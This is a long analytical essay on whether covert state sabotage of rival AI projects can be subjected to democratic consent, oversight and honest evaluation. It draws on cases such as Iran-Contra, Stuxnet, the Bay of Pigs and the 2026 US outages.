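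Congress can also end an operation. In the winter of 1975 to 1976, it cut off funds for the CIA's support of armed groups in Angola, despite President Gerald Ford's objections. But press reports had already exposed the operation, and legislators debated it publicly. Angola is therefore better evidence for the power of an informed Congress than for the power of secret oversight.

In *Secret but Constrained* (2019), Gregory Smith finds that opposition from political elites, especially in Congress, can make American presidents less likely to start covert operations. This goes against the common view that leaders use secrecy to escape domestic opposition. If he is right, the change of majority in January 2027 might restrain covert action even before Himes's committee opens an investigation.

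His evidence has limits when applied to AI. Researchers can count only the covert operations that have become known, and a president who expects opposition may also hide operations more carefully. Earlier operations usually required money, weapons and foreign partners, which Congress could question. Corrupting a training run might require only a small team and a software flaw. Cyber Command could also carry out such an attack without a finding, so the president would not have to report to the intelligence committees beforehand.

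The Iran-Contra affair shows how a president can avoid telling the committees about a major covert action. Congressional Research Service (2006) describes an informal agreement between the Senate Intelligence Committee and William Casey, then head of the CIA, on how he would report covert actions. In 1986 they added that the committee would get advance notice when an operation first supplied significant military equipment. The committee negotiated this without knowing that, several months earlier, Reagan had signed a finding that authorised just such a shipment, the secret transfer of missiles to Iran.

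Congress tightened the law afterwards, but agencies can still fail to report. FAS's *Congress Not Told of Covert Action, Committee Complains* quotes a committee that was "dismayed" to learn it had not been told of a significant covert action. The agencies called the failure inadvertent. In response, the committee adopted a provision that would require the CIA's inspector general to audit every covert action programme at least once every three years. Such audits could find operations that officials forgot or chose not to report, but they would not cover sabotage by Cyber Command.

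## Public consent to the risk of retaliation

Legislators who let a sabotage plan go ahead accept a risk on behalf of other people. If the rival retaliates, it may attack a bank, an oil company or a cloud provider, and customers will first notice when their cards stop working. Whether those customers consented to the risk depends on what counts as consent.

### Consent to an operation, a policy or a government

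Citizens consent to an operation when they approve a particular act, such as corrupting one company's training run next month. They consent to a policy when they accept a rule about when their government may carry out such acts. An election authorises officials to decide within the law, including on matters voters never considered. Acquiescence is only the absence of protest. People may acquiesce because they approve, because they know nothing about the matter, or because they see no way to change it.

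David Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that acquiescence is weak evidence of consent. To say that people consent to their government by staying in the country, he wrote, is like saying that a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on the ship, when he was carried aboard asleep and could leave only by jumping into the sea. Citizens whose government secretly sabotages a foreign laboratory are in a worse position, because the man learns of his situation when he wakes, while they may not know that they have been exposed to the risk of retaliation.

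Electoral authorisation carries more weight because American voters can read the law on covert action and know that it lets the president they elect order secret operations. This gives the president a legitimate power to decide, but it does not show that voters accepted a particular danger. Voters can withdraw that authority only at the next election, and only for reasons they have heard about.

Governments need citizens' consent to a policy of conflict, even when they have good reason not to seek it for each operation. Defenders of secrecy may object that citizens never approve individual operations. British and American voters, for example, were not asked to approve the plan for the Normandy landings in 1944, because a vote would have revealed the landing site to the German army. But those voters knew that their countries were at war with Germany and that Germany would fight back.

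Consent to a policy can also be too vague to mean much. Voters who accept "covert action", like patients who accept "treatment", have learned little about what they are agreeing to. To consent to the risk of retaliation, voters would need to know roughly what kinds of targets their government is willing to attack, by what means, and how serious a reprisal it is prepared to provoke.

### Dahl's argument against rule by guardians

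In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl asked who should decide about such risks. He had already written in a 1953 essay that democratic processes "do not operate effectively" on atomic energy policy (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2016). He summarised the book's argument in a lecture in Chile, published in Spanish as *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985).

Dahl argued against guardianship, the idea that a small group with superior knowledge and virtue should rule. Plato gave the classic defence of it in *The Republic*. Nuclear weapons seem to be the best modern case for it, because few subjects are as complicated and none matters to as many people. True guardians would need moral understanding, technical knowledge and the will to pursue the public good. Dahl denied that nuclear experts had a special claim to any of these.

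Nuclear strategy depends on moral questions, such as how much risk of war is acceptable, which targets are permissible, and whether surrender could ever be better than fighting on. Experts' training does not make them better at answering these questions, and Dahl suspected that it might even dull their moral sensitivity.

He also thought experts were less reliable on technical matters than they appeared. The United States decided to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, although critics warned, largely from common sense, that the Soviet Union would copy the idea. It did, and arms control became harder. As late as 1982, the warning centre of the North American air defence command had no reliable emergency power supply.

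Dahl's most useful argument for a conflict over AI is that experts are just as inconsistent about risk as everyone else. He borrowed an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a new disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would certainly save 200 of them. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the first programme, but when the researchers describe the same two programmes in different words, most choose the second.

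Real decisions are harder, because nobody knows the probabilities. Dahl imagined one strategy that had a good chance of preventing nuclear war indefinitely but would kill almost every American if it failed, and another that was much less likely to prevent war but would kill perhaps a quarter of them if it failed. He concluded that such a choice has no expert answer. Sabotaging an AI project is a similar choice, because it might make a rival less likely to build superintelligence first but make an attack on the power grid at home more likely. An engineer can help estimate both chances, with large errors, but has no special knowledge of how many blackouts the delay is worth.

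If there is no expert answer, the decision belongs to the people who will live with the result, or to representatives they have authorised on terms they understand. Dahl accepted delegation but worried, in a passage quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear weapons are not only a threat to our survival but democracy*, that most citizens may know too little to set safe terms for it. In that case they have "alienated" their authority, meaning they have given it away and cannot take it back. Elections continue, but on that subject guardians rule in practice. A secret policy of sabotage would have this effect even on well-informed citizens, because they could not take back a power they did not know anyone was using.

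Dahl had earlier offered a simpler reason for giving people a say, proposing in *After the Revolution?* (1970) that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to take part in that government. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that being affected is not enough. If four men propose marriage to one woman, her answer will affect all their lives, but they do not get to vote on it. Nozick's example is convincing because the woman is deciding about her own life. Citizens have a claim that the suitors lack, because officials who order sabotage are using power that citizens lent them and exposing those citizens to danger in their name.

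Leaving a rival's project alone is also risky. If the rival loses control of a superintelligent system, the government's own citizens will suffer from a decision they did not make either. Whichever risk a government chooses, some people will not have agreed to it. Having a say therefore has to mean that a majority, or its representatives, can compare the risks and choose between them, not that each person has a veto.

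The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. Dahl acknowledged that American nuclear officials were at least formally subject to political control, so they were not guardians in Plato's full sense. Americans also knew that their country had nuclear missiles and that Soviet missiles were aimed at them. In June 1982 a huge crowd marched in New York to demand a halt to the arms race. Citizens would have less chance to object to a secret sabotage campaign, although it would probably put far fewer lives at risk than nuclear war would.

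Sterre van Buuren is more pessimistic than Dahl about the nuclear case. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, she examines the concentration of power in the executive, the limits on agreeing a strategy in advance, and secrecy, and concludes that no existing idea of nuclear strategy is sufficiently compatible with democracy. The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* gives her example of people who bore a risk without knowing it. Secrecy made it easier for France's nuclear testing programme in Polynesia to expose thousands of civilians to radioactive contamination.

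Dahl's last defence of democracy was that people who make their own mistakes can learn from them. This argument is weak if the mistake leads to nuclear war. It is stronger if the mistake leads to a smaller reprisal, such as an attack on a bank, but only if people find out what provoked the attack.

### The attacks on Saudi Aramco and American banks

In 2012 hackers linked to Iran attacked the Saudi state oil company and a series of American banks. The Stuxnet computer worm had come to light two years earlier, and in June 2012 the New York Times reported in detail that the United States and Israel had used it against Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz.

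The attack on Saudi Aramco came on 15 August 2012, when many of its employees were at home for a religious holiday. Malicious software called Shamoon erased data on about 30,000 of the company's computers and replaced files with part of a picture of a burning American flag. Aramco said oil production continued because its production systems were on separate networks, but the company took well over a week to restore its main internal network.

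The attacks on the banks did less lasting damage but affected more of the public. Attackers flooded the banks' websites with so much traffic that customers could not reach them. According to an American indictment of March 2016, the campaign began in December 2011, became almost weekly in September 2012 and lasted until mid-2013. It hit 46 financial institutions on at least 176 days, shut hundreds of thousands of customers out of their online accounts and cost the banks tens of millions of dollars. The indictment charged seven Iranians employed by two companies that prosecutors said worked for the Iranian government, but none of the seven has been tried.

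The best public evidence that the attacks on the banks were retaliation is a National Security Agency memo from April 2013, which The Intercept published in 2015. The memo cited intercepted communications in attributing the bank attacks to anger over Western actions against Iran's nuclear programme, and said that senior Iranian officials knew of the attacks. It linked the Aramco attack to a different provocation, an April 2012 attack in which someone erased data at Iran's own oil ministry, and suggested that Iran had learned from it.

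There are also reasons to doubt that the attacks were retaliation for Stuxnet. The intercepts remain secret, and "Western actions" could include economic sanctions and the killing of Iranian nuclear scientists as well as Stuxnet. The United States imposed sanctions on Iran's central bank at the end of 2011, which would explain why the attackers chose banks. Saudi Arabia had offered to replace Iranian oil that sanctions kept off the market, which would explain why they chose Aramco. The groups that claimed the attacks gave other motives. One said it was punishing Saudi Arabia for its conduct in Syria and Bahrain, and the other said it was protesting against an American video that insulted the Prophet Muhammad. These claims may have been cover stories, though Iran denied any part in the attacks.

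Iran was therefore probably responsible, and probably retaliating for something, but it is much less certain that it was retaliating for the sabotage at Natanz. Someone asked to accept a policy of sabotage would still want to know this history, because people weigh the reprisals that could plausibly follow, not only those that are certain to.

American officials did not help the public make this connection. In October 2012 Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned in a New York speech of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". He described the attacks on the banks and on Aramco, and said Iran was trying to use cyberspace to its advantage. He did not mention that the United States might have attacked Iran first. A bank customer who heard the speech could reasonably have demanded better defences or a tougher policy towards Iran, but would have had no reason to ask whether the earlier sabotage had been worth it.

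In March 2026, Iranian drones also struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. Amazon confirmed structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting. The companies that rented computing power there, and their customers, had no part in the decision to attack Iran.

Strikes on companies' data centres in an open war are weak evidence of how a state would respond to the sabotage of a training run, but they show that an attacker may consider such buildings legitimate or at least convenient targets. A state that wanted to retaliate in kind for an attack on its AI project would have many to choose from, some in allied countries whose people had no vote on the sabotage.

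### How an attack could stay hidden at home

A government could hide a rival's retaliation from its citizens, and the law would sometimes make this easier. Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, has required listed companies to disclose a cyber incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business, but does not have to say who was responsible.

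The rule lets a company delay disclosure by up to 30 days if the attorney general tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The attorney general can extend the delay by another 30 days and, in extraordinary circumstances involving national security, by a final 60. Any further delay needs the SEC's agreement. The attorney general can therefore postpone disclosure by about four months without approval from the SEC or a court.

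F5, an American company whose products manage traffic to the servers of many large organisations, has used this provision. It learned in August 2025 that hackers working for a foreign state had broken into its systems. The Justice Department approved a delay in September, and F5 told the public in mid-October, without naming the state. The hackers had stolen source code and information about flaws that F5 had not yet repaired, so the delay gave it time to prepare repairs. The secrecy lasted only a few weeks and probably protected F5's customers.

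The rule has gaps that matter more than the delay. It applies only to companies that must report to the SEC, which excludes many privately owned AI developers. It also depends on what the company knows. In the earlier example of the spoiled training run, the company might honestly conclude that it had nothing to report. The government knew more, but the rule would not require it to tell investors anything.

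An attack on a bank or an airport would be harder to keep secret, because thousands of people would notice the disruption. But they might not know that an attack had caused it.

### The outages of November 2026

Technical failures in the United States in November 2026 showed how hard it is for the public to tell a technical failure from an attack. On Friday 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for about four hours after controllers began losing radar and radio signals. The stoppage led to more than 16,000 cancelled flights, according to Gulf News' *How a router installation in rural Arkansas brought US air travel*. Over the next few days, outages hit several large banks, Microsoft, Apple and an internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA).

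Officials responded quickly and in public. At a House hearing on 18 November, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said the failures came from separate maintenance and technical changes, not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. The FBI's deputy director reported no sign of malicious activity. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, put his confidence at 98 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *‘Malicious’ activity not behind US tech outages, say security officials*.

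Some legislators wanted more than an absence of evidence of an attack. CBS News' *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks* describes how Representative Dan Goldman, a Democrat, repeatedly asked Clayton whether the NSA's own upgrades had caused its outage. Clayton answered that nothing pointed to an outside attacker. Goldman replied that the cause had to be either internal or external, and accused him of avoiding the question. Both men had a point. Investigators can rule out the attackers they know how to look for well before they can prove what did happen, but in the meantime, listeners who already distrust the government may think officials are being evasive.

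Senators from both parties had doubts. Josh Hawley, a Republican, said he found it "really hard to believe" that a router in Arkansas had caused the outages, according to Head Topics' *Republicans and MAGA demand answers as Trump downplays tech outages*. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, thought the timing too coincidental. He asked the administration to appoint a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official explanation and report to Congress by 1 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026).

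Outside experts found officials' explanation for the outages plausible but incomplete. In WSB Radio's *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University is fairly confident that most of the outages came from a rush to repair newly discovered security flaws in old systems. Vasant Dhar of New York University complains that the public has received very little information. Chase blamed its outage on a software bug, and Apple on an internal update. Some financial firms later reported cyberattacks on their suppliers but said these had not interrupted their services.

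The later findings on the FAA support the officials. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports the results of a preliminary investigation, which the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress on 1 December. A technician for the contractor L3Harris had tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, in October. He tried again on 13 November, unaware that the fibre-optic line he was connecting had a fault. When he forced the installation through, the router flooded a backup line with messages, and the flood spread across the network. WSOC-TV's *FAA leader to face Congress* adds that the flood disrupted 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic.

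The explanation Hawley found hard to believe was thus essentially correct, and none of the accounts involves an attacker. But the details took 18 days to reach the public, and the parties still disagreed about who was at fault. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, while the maker of the new router believed its device had worked as the installer configured it.

This was an accident in a public system, with a named technician, a contractor willing to publish a statement and an agency head answering questions in Congress. Outsiders would have none of these if a training run were corrupted. The corruption would not strand passengers or freeze bank accounts, so people outside the company might not know there was anything to explain.

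The episode also suggests a drawback of habitual silence. Clayton and his colleagues could say plainly that no foreign state was responsible, which a government whose policy was never to comment could not have done. A government that had passed off an earlier attack as an accident could have said the same, but fewer people would have believed it.

### What Americans think of secrecy and success

Surveys suggest that Americans dislike covert action when asked about it in advance. In January 2012 a poll asked 1,000 American adults how far the United States should go to stop Iran from producing a nuclear weapon. The options were no action, economic sanctions, covert action and military action, and more respondents chose military action than covert action. By then, if later press reports are right, their government had been secretly sabotaging Iran's programme for years. The poll is weak evidence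 that Americans would have objected to the sabotage, since someone willing to go as far as military action might also have accepted it.

The political scientist Rachel Myrick, who cites the poll, points out that people may dislike covert action for reasons other than secrecy, such as expecting it to fail. Her paper *Why So Secretive?* (2020) reports three experiments designed to separate these reasons. She ran each one online in November 2018 with 1,000 American adults.

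Every participant read two fictional stories, one about a brutal dictator and one about a civil war that threatened to spread. In each story the US government intervened by sending a small military force, though in two of the experiments it sometimes sent money and weapons instead. The government told the public about the operation in one story and kept it completely secret in the other. Participants rated their approval of the operation from 1 to 7. Myrick then told them whether it had succeeded after a year and asked them to rate it again.

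Some participants in the second experiment were also told that more than 80 per cent of the public opposed interfering in the country. In the third, the secret version of the story said military experts had agreed that secrecy would not affect the outcome. The table gives the average change in approval, in points on the 7-point scale.

| Experiment | Secrecy, before the outcome is known | Secrecy, after the outcome is known | Success instead of failure |
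|---|---|---|---|
| First: ordinary secrecy | −0.60 | −0.16 | +1.20 |
| Second: sometimes against public opinion | −0.57 | −0.29 | +1.21 |
| Third: secrecy with no military advantage | −0.89 | −0.55 | +1.19 |

Secrecy made the operations less popular, but success had an effect 2.5 to 6.5 times as large, depending on the experiment and the statistical model. Public opposition also lowered approval, by about 0.3 points before participants knew the outcome, but Myrick found no evidence that people minded secrecy more when the government was defying the majority. When she repeated the first experiment with new participants who learned the outcome along with all the other information, secrecy had an even smaller effect.

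Myrick concludes that voters may hold leaders accountable for results rather than for how they achieved them. If so, leaders would have a reason to act covertly whenever they expect to succeed, even if the operation might become public.

The third experiment is the most relevant to tacit mutual secrecy, which hides little from the rival. Participants objected most to secrecy that served no military purpose, and much of their objection remained after they learned the outcome. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* (Myrick 2023) found a similar pattern in diplomacy. People accepted secrecy more readily when it protected sensitive information or made an agreement more likely, and less readily when a government used it to avoid criticism at home. A government that justified its silence by the danger of escalation would have to persuade people that this was its real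 reason.

These results do not show that Americans would accept the risk of retaliation. Myrick told her participants that no American had died, and neither story involved a powerful rival that could strike back. She also told them things the public would not know in a real conflict, including that the operation had taken place.

Approval after a success is also different from consent to a risk. Suppose that sabotaging a rival's AI project has a one-in-ten chance of provoking a devastating cyberattack. Nine times out of ten, the attack does not come, and voters who judge by results may reward the leader for good judgement. They might have refused the same gamble if asked in advance, and Dahl thought they should have that choice. A leader who knows this has an incentive to act first and let the public find out later, if at all.

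Officials can also influence what people think a secret operation achieved. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) used experiments to test selective disclosures, such as remarks to the press by unnamed officials, and argues that they can raise support for military force because people infer that the policy is working. If officials told reporters anonymously that sabotage had set a rival's AI project back by two years, many voters might approve, although they could not check the claim and might not know how the rival had retaliated.

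## Honest evaluation of whether the strategy works

An official who tells reporters that sabotage set a rival's AI project back by two years may sincerely believe it. Finding out whether it is true takes four things:

1. A stated aim, fixed before the operation, so that officials cannot pick a flattering one afterwards.
2. Data on the outcome, including the costs.
3. An estimate of what would have happened without the operation.
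4. Judges who gain nothing from the answer.

Secrecy makes each of these harder to get. A government that never announces its aim can quietly change it. Under MAIM, for example, the saboteurs might want to end a rival's bid for AI dominance, slow it down, or frighten the rival into negotiating. An operation could achieve one of these aims and fail at the others, and if nobody else knows which one the saboteurs had, they can claim success for whichever they achieved.

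The victim controls most of the data on the outcome, and the attacker's own agencies control the rest. Some of the harm falls on people far from the operation, like the American bank customers whom Iranian hackers may have targeted in retaliation for Stuxnet. To estimate what would have happened without the operation, the agencies need specialists who know how often similar projects fail without interference, and many of those specialists have no security clearance. Most of the people who know enough to judge a secret operation planned or approved it, and their careers may depend on the verdict.

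### The Bay of Pigs and the missing critics

The same weaknesses can spoil the decision to begin an operation. In March 1960 President Eisenhower approved a CIA programme to replace Fidel Castro's government in Cuba, with a budget of $4.4 million. Small teams of Cuban exiles would slip into the country and build up a resistance. By April 1961, under President Kennedy, the programme had turned into a landing by about 1,500 exiles, and it eventually cost more than $46 million. American intelligence estimated that Castro had 32,000 soldiers and 200,000 militiamen. His forces defeated the landing within three days.

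The CIA's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, investigated the failure, and his staff interviewed about 125 agency employees. In *Survey Report by CIA Inspector General Kirkpatrick, October 1961*, he criticised the agency for never having its best people, especially those who had no part in the plan, give it a "cold and objective appraisal". The clandestine service's chief of operations heard at least twice that the project was in dangerous disarray, but declined to get involved. Three senior advisory staffs had little say, and the committee that normally reviewed projects never examined this one.

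The planners also judged their own evidence. Their four-officer intelligence unit helped persuade them that the landing would set off an uprising against Castro. The project's regular intelligence section might have questioned this, but its chief was not invited to staff meetings, could not enter the war room for security reasons, and had no clearance to see aerial photographs. Kirkpatrick found that the CIA had no intelligence showing that Cubans would join the invaders in significant numbers. He blamed the agency for not telling Kennedy that success had become doubtful.

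The CIA had also left itself room to claim success even if Castro stayed in power. In February 1961 it told Kennedy that the exiles might well bring Castro down and would at least start a destructive civil war. The military's Joint Chiefs of Staff had approved an earlier version of the plan, but they later said that the CIA presented the final version only orally, so their staffs could not study it properly.

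By then secrecy was doing little to help the planners surprise Castro. American newspapers had been reporting on the exiles' recruitment and training for more than three months, and Kirkpatrick called plausible denial "a pathetic illusion". Yet the planners used obsolete bombers because better aircraft would have suggested American involvement, and the security rules still kept information from the CIA's own analysts.

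The planners even kept secrets from each other. Richard Bissell, who ran the CIA's clandestine service, probably expected an assassin to kill Castro before the exiles landed, according to the CIA historian Michael Warner in *The CIA's Internal Probe of the Bay of Pigs Affair* (1998). The officers working on the invasion did not know about the assassination plots, so they could not ask what would happen if the plots failed. Warner also cites the historian Piero Gleijeses, who found that the White House and the CIA expected different things to happen if the exiles were defeated on the beach. Kennedy's advisers believed the exiles could escape and fight on as guerrillas. The CIA's leaders said they believed this too, but tacitly assumed Kennedy would send in American troops.

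Secrecy was only one cause of the failure. Kirkpatrick put most of the blame on poor management and staffing, and haste also discouraged second thoughts. Kennedy did hear from one prominent critic. Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, gave him a memo opposing the invasion and spoke against it at a meeting on 4 April 1961. But Fulbright argued mainly on moral and political grounds and was in a poor position to challenge the forecast of an uprising, and the analysts who could have challenged it were not at the meeting.

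### The disputed results of Stuxnet

Analysts can disagree about what an operation achieved even when they have unusually good data. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly counted the centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant in Natanz while Stuxnet was attacking them. The number installed peaked at 8,692 in November 2009, and Iran then withdrew about 1,000, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

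In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2010), David Albright and two colleagues proposed Stuxnet as a possible cause of the centrifuge losses at Natanz. Iran's centrifuges were fragile, and officials close to the IAEA said that up to ten per cent could fail in an ordinary year. At that rate Iran would have lost about 870 a year, or roughly 220 in three months. Losing 1,000 within a few months is well above normal, though the number alone does not identify the cause.

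Some later writers, including Van Dine (2017), state as fact that Stuxnet, rather than ordinary mechanical failure, caused the breakages. The security consultant Ralph Langner, who analysed the code, is more careful in *To Kill a Centrifuge*. He points out that outsiders don't know how many of the plant's control devices the worm infected, so its effect is unclear. When enrichment at Natanz briefly stopped in November 2010, Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010) called the halt "mysterious" in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* and could only ask whether Stuxnet was responsible.

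Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear programme vary more widely than estimates of the damage. In June 2012 the New York Times reported that the Obama administration had internally estimated the delay at 18 months to two years, but that other experts inside and outside the government were more sceptical. The officials responsible for the operation had produced one of the most favourable estimates of its results. They may have had better information than outsiders, but they also had more reason to want a high estimate.

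Albright's institute found a smaller effect. In a later report, quoted by the Iran Times, it concluded that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion. But Stuxnet had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium, which Iran could have enriched further to make a bomb. The institute added that the centrifuge losses might matter more than they seemed, because Iran may have had enough materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type and had already lost about 1,000 in routine operation.

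The political scientist Jon Lindsay, in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), judged that Stuxnet produced at best "only a temporary slow-down" in the rate of enrichment. The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank that quotes him, adds that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013. This nearly tenfold growth shows that Stuxnet did not stop the programme, though the stock might have grown faster without it. To measure Stuxnet's effect, analysts would have to estimate how many centrifuges Iran would otherwise have run, given that sanctions and shortages of materials were also limiting the programme.

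Ivanka Barzashka went further than Lindsay in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), calling the evidence of damage "circumstantial and inconclusive". She argued that Stuxnet may have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses that its engineers would not otherwise have found. Datamation's *Stuxnet May Have Strengthened Iran's Nuclear Capabilities* quotes her conclusion that Iran increased its potential to build weapons "while the world thought its nuclear programme had been set back". If she is right, the belief that Stuxnet had worked could have made other governments less alert. But her argument also depends on an estimate of what would have happened without Stuxnet, because Iran installed more centrifuges after the worm was discovered and might have done so anyway.

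These analysts were partly measuring different things. Albright's institute counted broken machines, Lindsay looked at the rate of enrichment, and Barzashka considered how close Iran came to being able to make a weapon. Because no aim was published, nobody can say which measure matters most. The New York Times report described another aim, to persuade Israel that it did not need to bomb Iran's nuclear sites. Israel did not bomb Natanz in those years, so Stuxnet may have succeeded by that measure even if it delayed the programme by only a few weeks. However, Israel had other reasons to hold back.

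Iranian statements were little help. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation claimed that his staff had found the virus before it could harm any equipment, but President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted damage to a limited number of centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. After an explosion and blackout at Natanz in April 2021, early reports likewise said that the plant was unharmed, but Iranian officials later acknowledged damage to centrifuges, the journalist Kim Zetter writes in *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*.

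### The missile trade that the public did not hear about

The public can at least debate Stuxnet's effects. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Americans spent years drawing conclusions without knowing that Kennedy had secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey as part of the deal.

In the public version of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy stood firm, the Soviet Union backed down, and the United States promised only not to invade Cuba. But his brother Robert had also secretly promised the Soviet ambassador that American Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey. Only a handful of advisers knew, and Vice President Lyndon Johnson was not one of them. In early 1963 the secretaries of state and defence assured congressional committees that there had been no deal, and by the end of April the missiles were gone from Turkey.

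Adlai Stevenson, one of the advisers who had suggested a trade during the crisis, suffered for it. In December 1962 a magazine article quoted an unnamed official saying Stevenson had "wanted a Munich", a reference to the surrender of Czech territory to Hitler in 1938. Readers could not know that Kennedy had agreed to something close to what Stevenson had proposed.

Leslie Gelb, a former Pentagon official and journalist, argued in a 2012 article for Foreign Policy that this deception damaged American foreign policy for fifty years. People came to believe that Kennedy had won by threats alone, so later presidents who considered compromise with an enemy risked looking weak beside him. Gelb thought this false lesson had influenced decisions from Vietnam to the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, who knew of the promise, admitted in *Danger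 and Survival* (1988) that by keeping the secret, he and his colleagues had misled their countrymen, their allies and their successors into thinking that firmness had been enough.

There are good reasons to doubt the stronger version of Gelb's argument. American leaders feared looking soft on communism well before 1962, especially after the communist victory in China in 1949, and would have found it hard to compromise over Vietnam in any case. People also seem to have kept believing the false lesson even after the secret came out. Six of Kennedy's former officials publicly confirmed the promise in 1982, but thirty years later Gelb complained that politicians still admired the myth.

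Historians also disagree about how much the trade mattered. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who used Soviet records for *One Hell of a Gamble* (1997), found that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had decided to withdraw his missiles before he heard about the offer on Turkey. If so, Kennedy's threats and his public promise not to invade may have been enough, and the public lesson was closer to the truth than Gelb allowed. Even then, voters could not weigh the two explanations because they had heard only one.

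A secret bargain over AI could mislead people in the same way. Suppose a state sabotaged a rival's large training run and privately agreed to relax its chip export controls if the rival halted the run. The rival halted it a month after the sabotage. If newspapers learned of the sabotage but not the concession, many readers would conclude that sabotage works. A later government might then try sabotage without offering a concession.

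### How often covert regime change succeeds

Single cases can mislead, so it would help to know how covert operations usually turn out. The best-known figures come from *Covert Regime Change* (2018), by the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke. Using declassified records, she counted 64 covert and six overt American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. Forces backed by the United States came to power in about 39 per cent of the covert attempts and about two-thirds of the overt ones.

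The comparison seems to favour open action, but six overt cases are too few to support a firm conclusion. One different result would have changed the overt success rate by 17 percentage points. Presidents also did not choose between the two methods at random. They may have used open force when victory looked likely or the stakes justified a large commitment, and covert action when an invasion would have been too expensive or too dangerous. Covert operations could therefore have failed more often because they faced harder targets or received fewer resources, not because they were covert.

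Like other studies of covert action, O'Rourke's leaves out operations that remain secret. Failures may be easier to find, since they tend to produce captured agents, angry exiles and official inquiries. A small, successful operation may produce none of these, which would make covert action look worse than it is. But officials may be more willing to release the files on their successes. Nobody can tell which bias is larger without knowing about the missing cases.

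Some of the counted successes may not be due to the CIA. In a 2016 Washington Post article, O'Rourke described 16 cases in which the United States secretly tried to influence foreign elections. The party it supported won 75 per cent of the time, but many of those parties were already ahead in the polls, and O'Rourke noted that it is impossible to say whether they would have won without help. A new government is also only the first step towards what the intervening state wants. In a separate 2016 study, O'Rourke and Alexander Downes found that replacing a foreign government seldom improves relations with the country.

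These figures concern coups, elections and rebel armies, so they are not a basis for predicting how often sabotage would delay an AI project. They do cast doubt on any official's claim that covert methods usually work. Nobody outside government has a complete list of attempts, and it is not clear that anyone inside government does.

### Measuring the effects of sabotage on an AI project

An attack on an AI project would probably be harder to evaluate than Stuxnet. Suppose an intelligence service expects a rival laboratory to finish a new model in June, give or take four months. The service corrupts the training run in March, and the model appears in December. The sabotage might explain the whole delay or none of it. The laboratory's chips may have arrived late, its engineers may have chosen a poor design, or the original forecast may have been wrong. If that forecast came from one of the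 opaque AI tools that worry Ashley Deeks, the analysts may not be able to explain why they expected the model in June.

The service could compare the laboratory with others in the same country that it did not attack. If their models were also six months late, a general chip shortage would be a more likely explanation than sabotage. But a country may have only a few comparable laboratories, and another country's spies may have attacked some of them. The most informative test would be to choose at random which laboratories to sabotage, but no government is likely to do that with something it considers a threat to its survival.

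The victim would have its own reasons to mislead. A company that admitted the damage might alarm its investors and show the attackers which methods worked. It could hide the loss by releasing an older model under a new name. A company whose project failed for ordinary reasons might tell its government that foreign saboteurs were to blame. No international inspectors count working chips or successful training runs the way the IAEA counted centrifuges.

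In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that AI progress is hard to observe even when nobody has attacked it. He points out that the MAIM proposal relies heavily on tracking a rival's chips, data centres and total computing power. These are poor measures of progress if a laboratory finds a better algorithm, a new model design or a way to learn from less data. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations with R1, a model it had developed with much less money and hardware than leading American models.

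Such errors can go in either direction. In one of Arnold's examples, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that it is close to superintelligence, which could lead to an unnecessary attack. In another, they miss a powerful new model design and do nothing. He adds that progress may be too fast for intelligence agencies to follow and may come from many laboratories in many places, and that a state would have good reason to spread false information that makes its projects look less advanced.

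These problems affect the review of an attack as much as the decision to launch it. If the attackers bombed or corrupted the equipment behind a harmless cloud service, they could later see that no superintelligence had appeared and conclude that they had prevented one. That outcome would also be consistent with the project never having been a threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility raises the chance of conflict, but that this is true of any race to superintelligence, not only of MAIM. They suggest that states could reduce the problem by verifying the location of chips and using AI to help inspect each other's data centres. They also say MAIM does not depend on attribution, since the prospect of sabotage can deter a state even if nobody can prove who carried it out.

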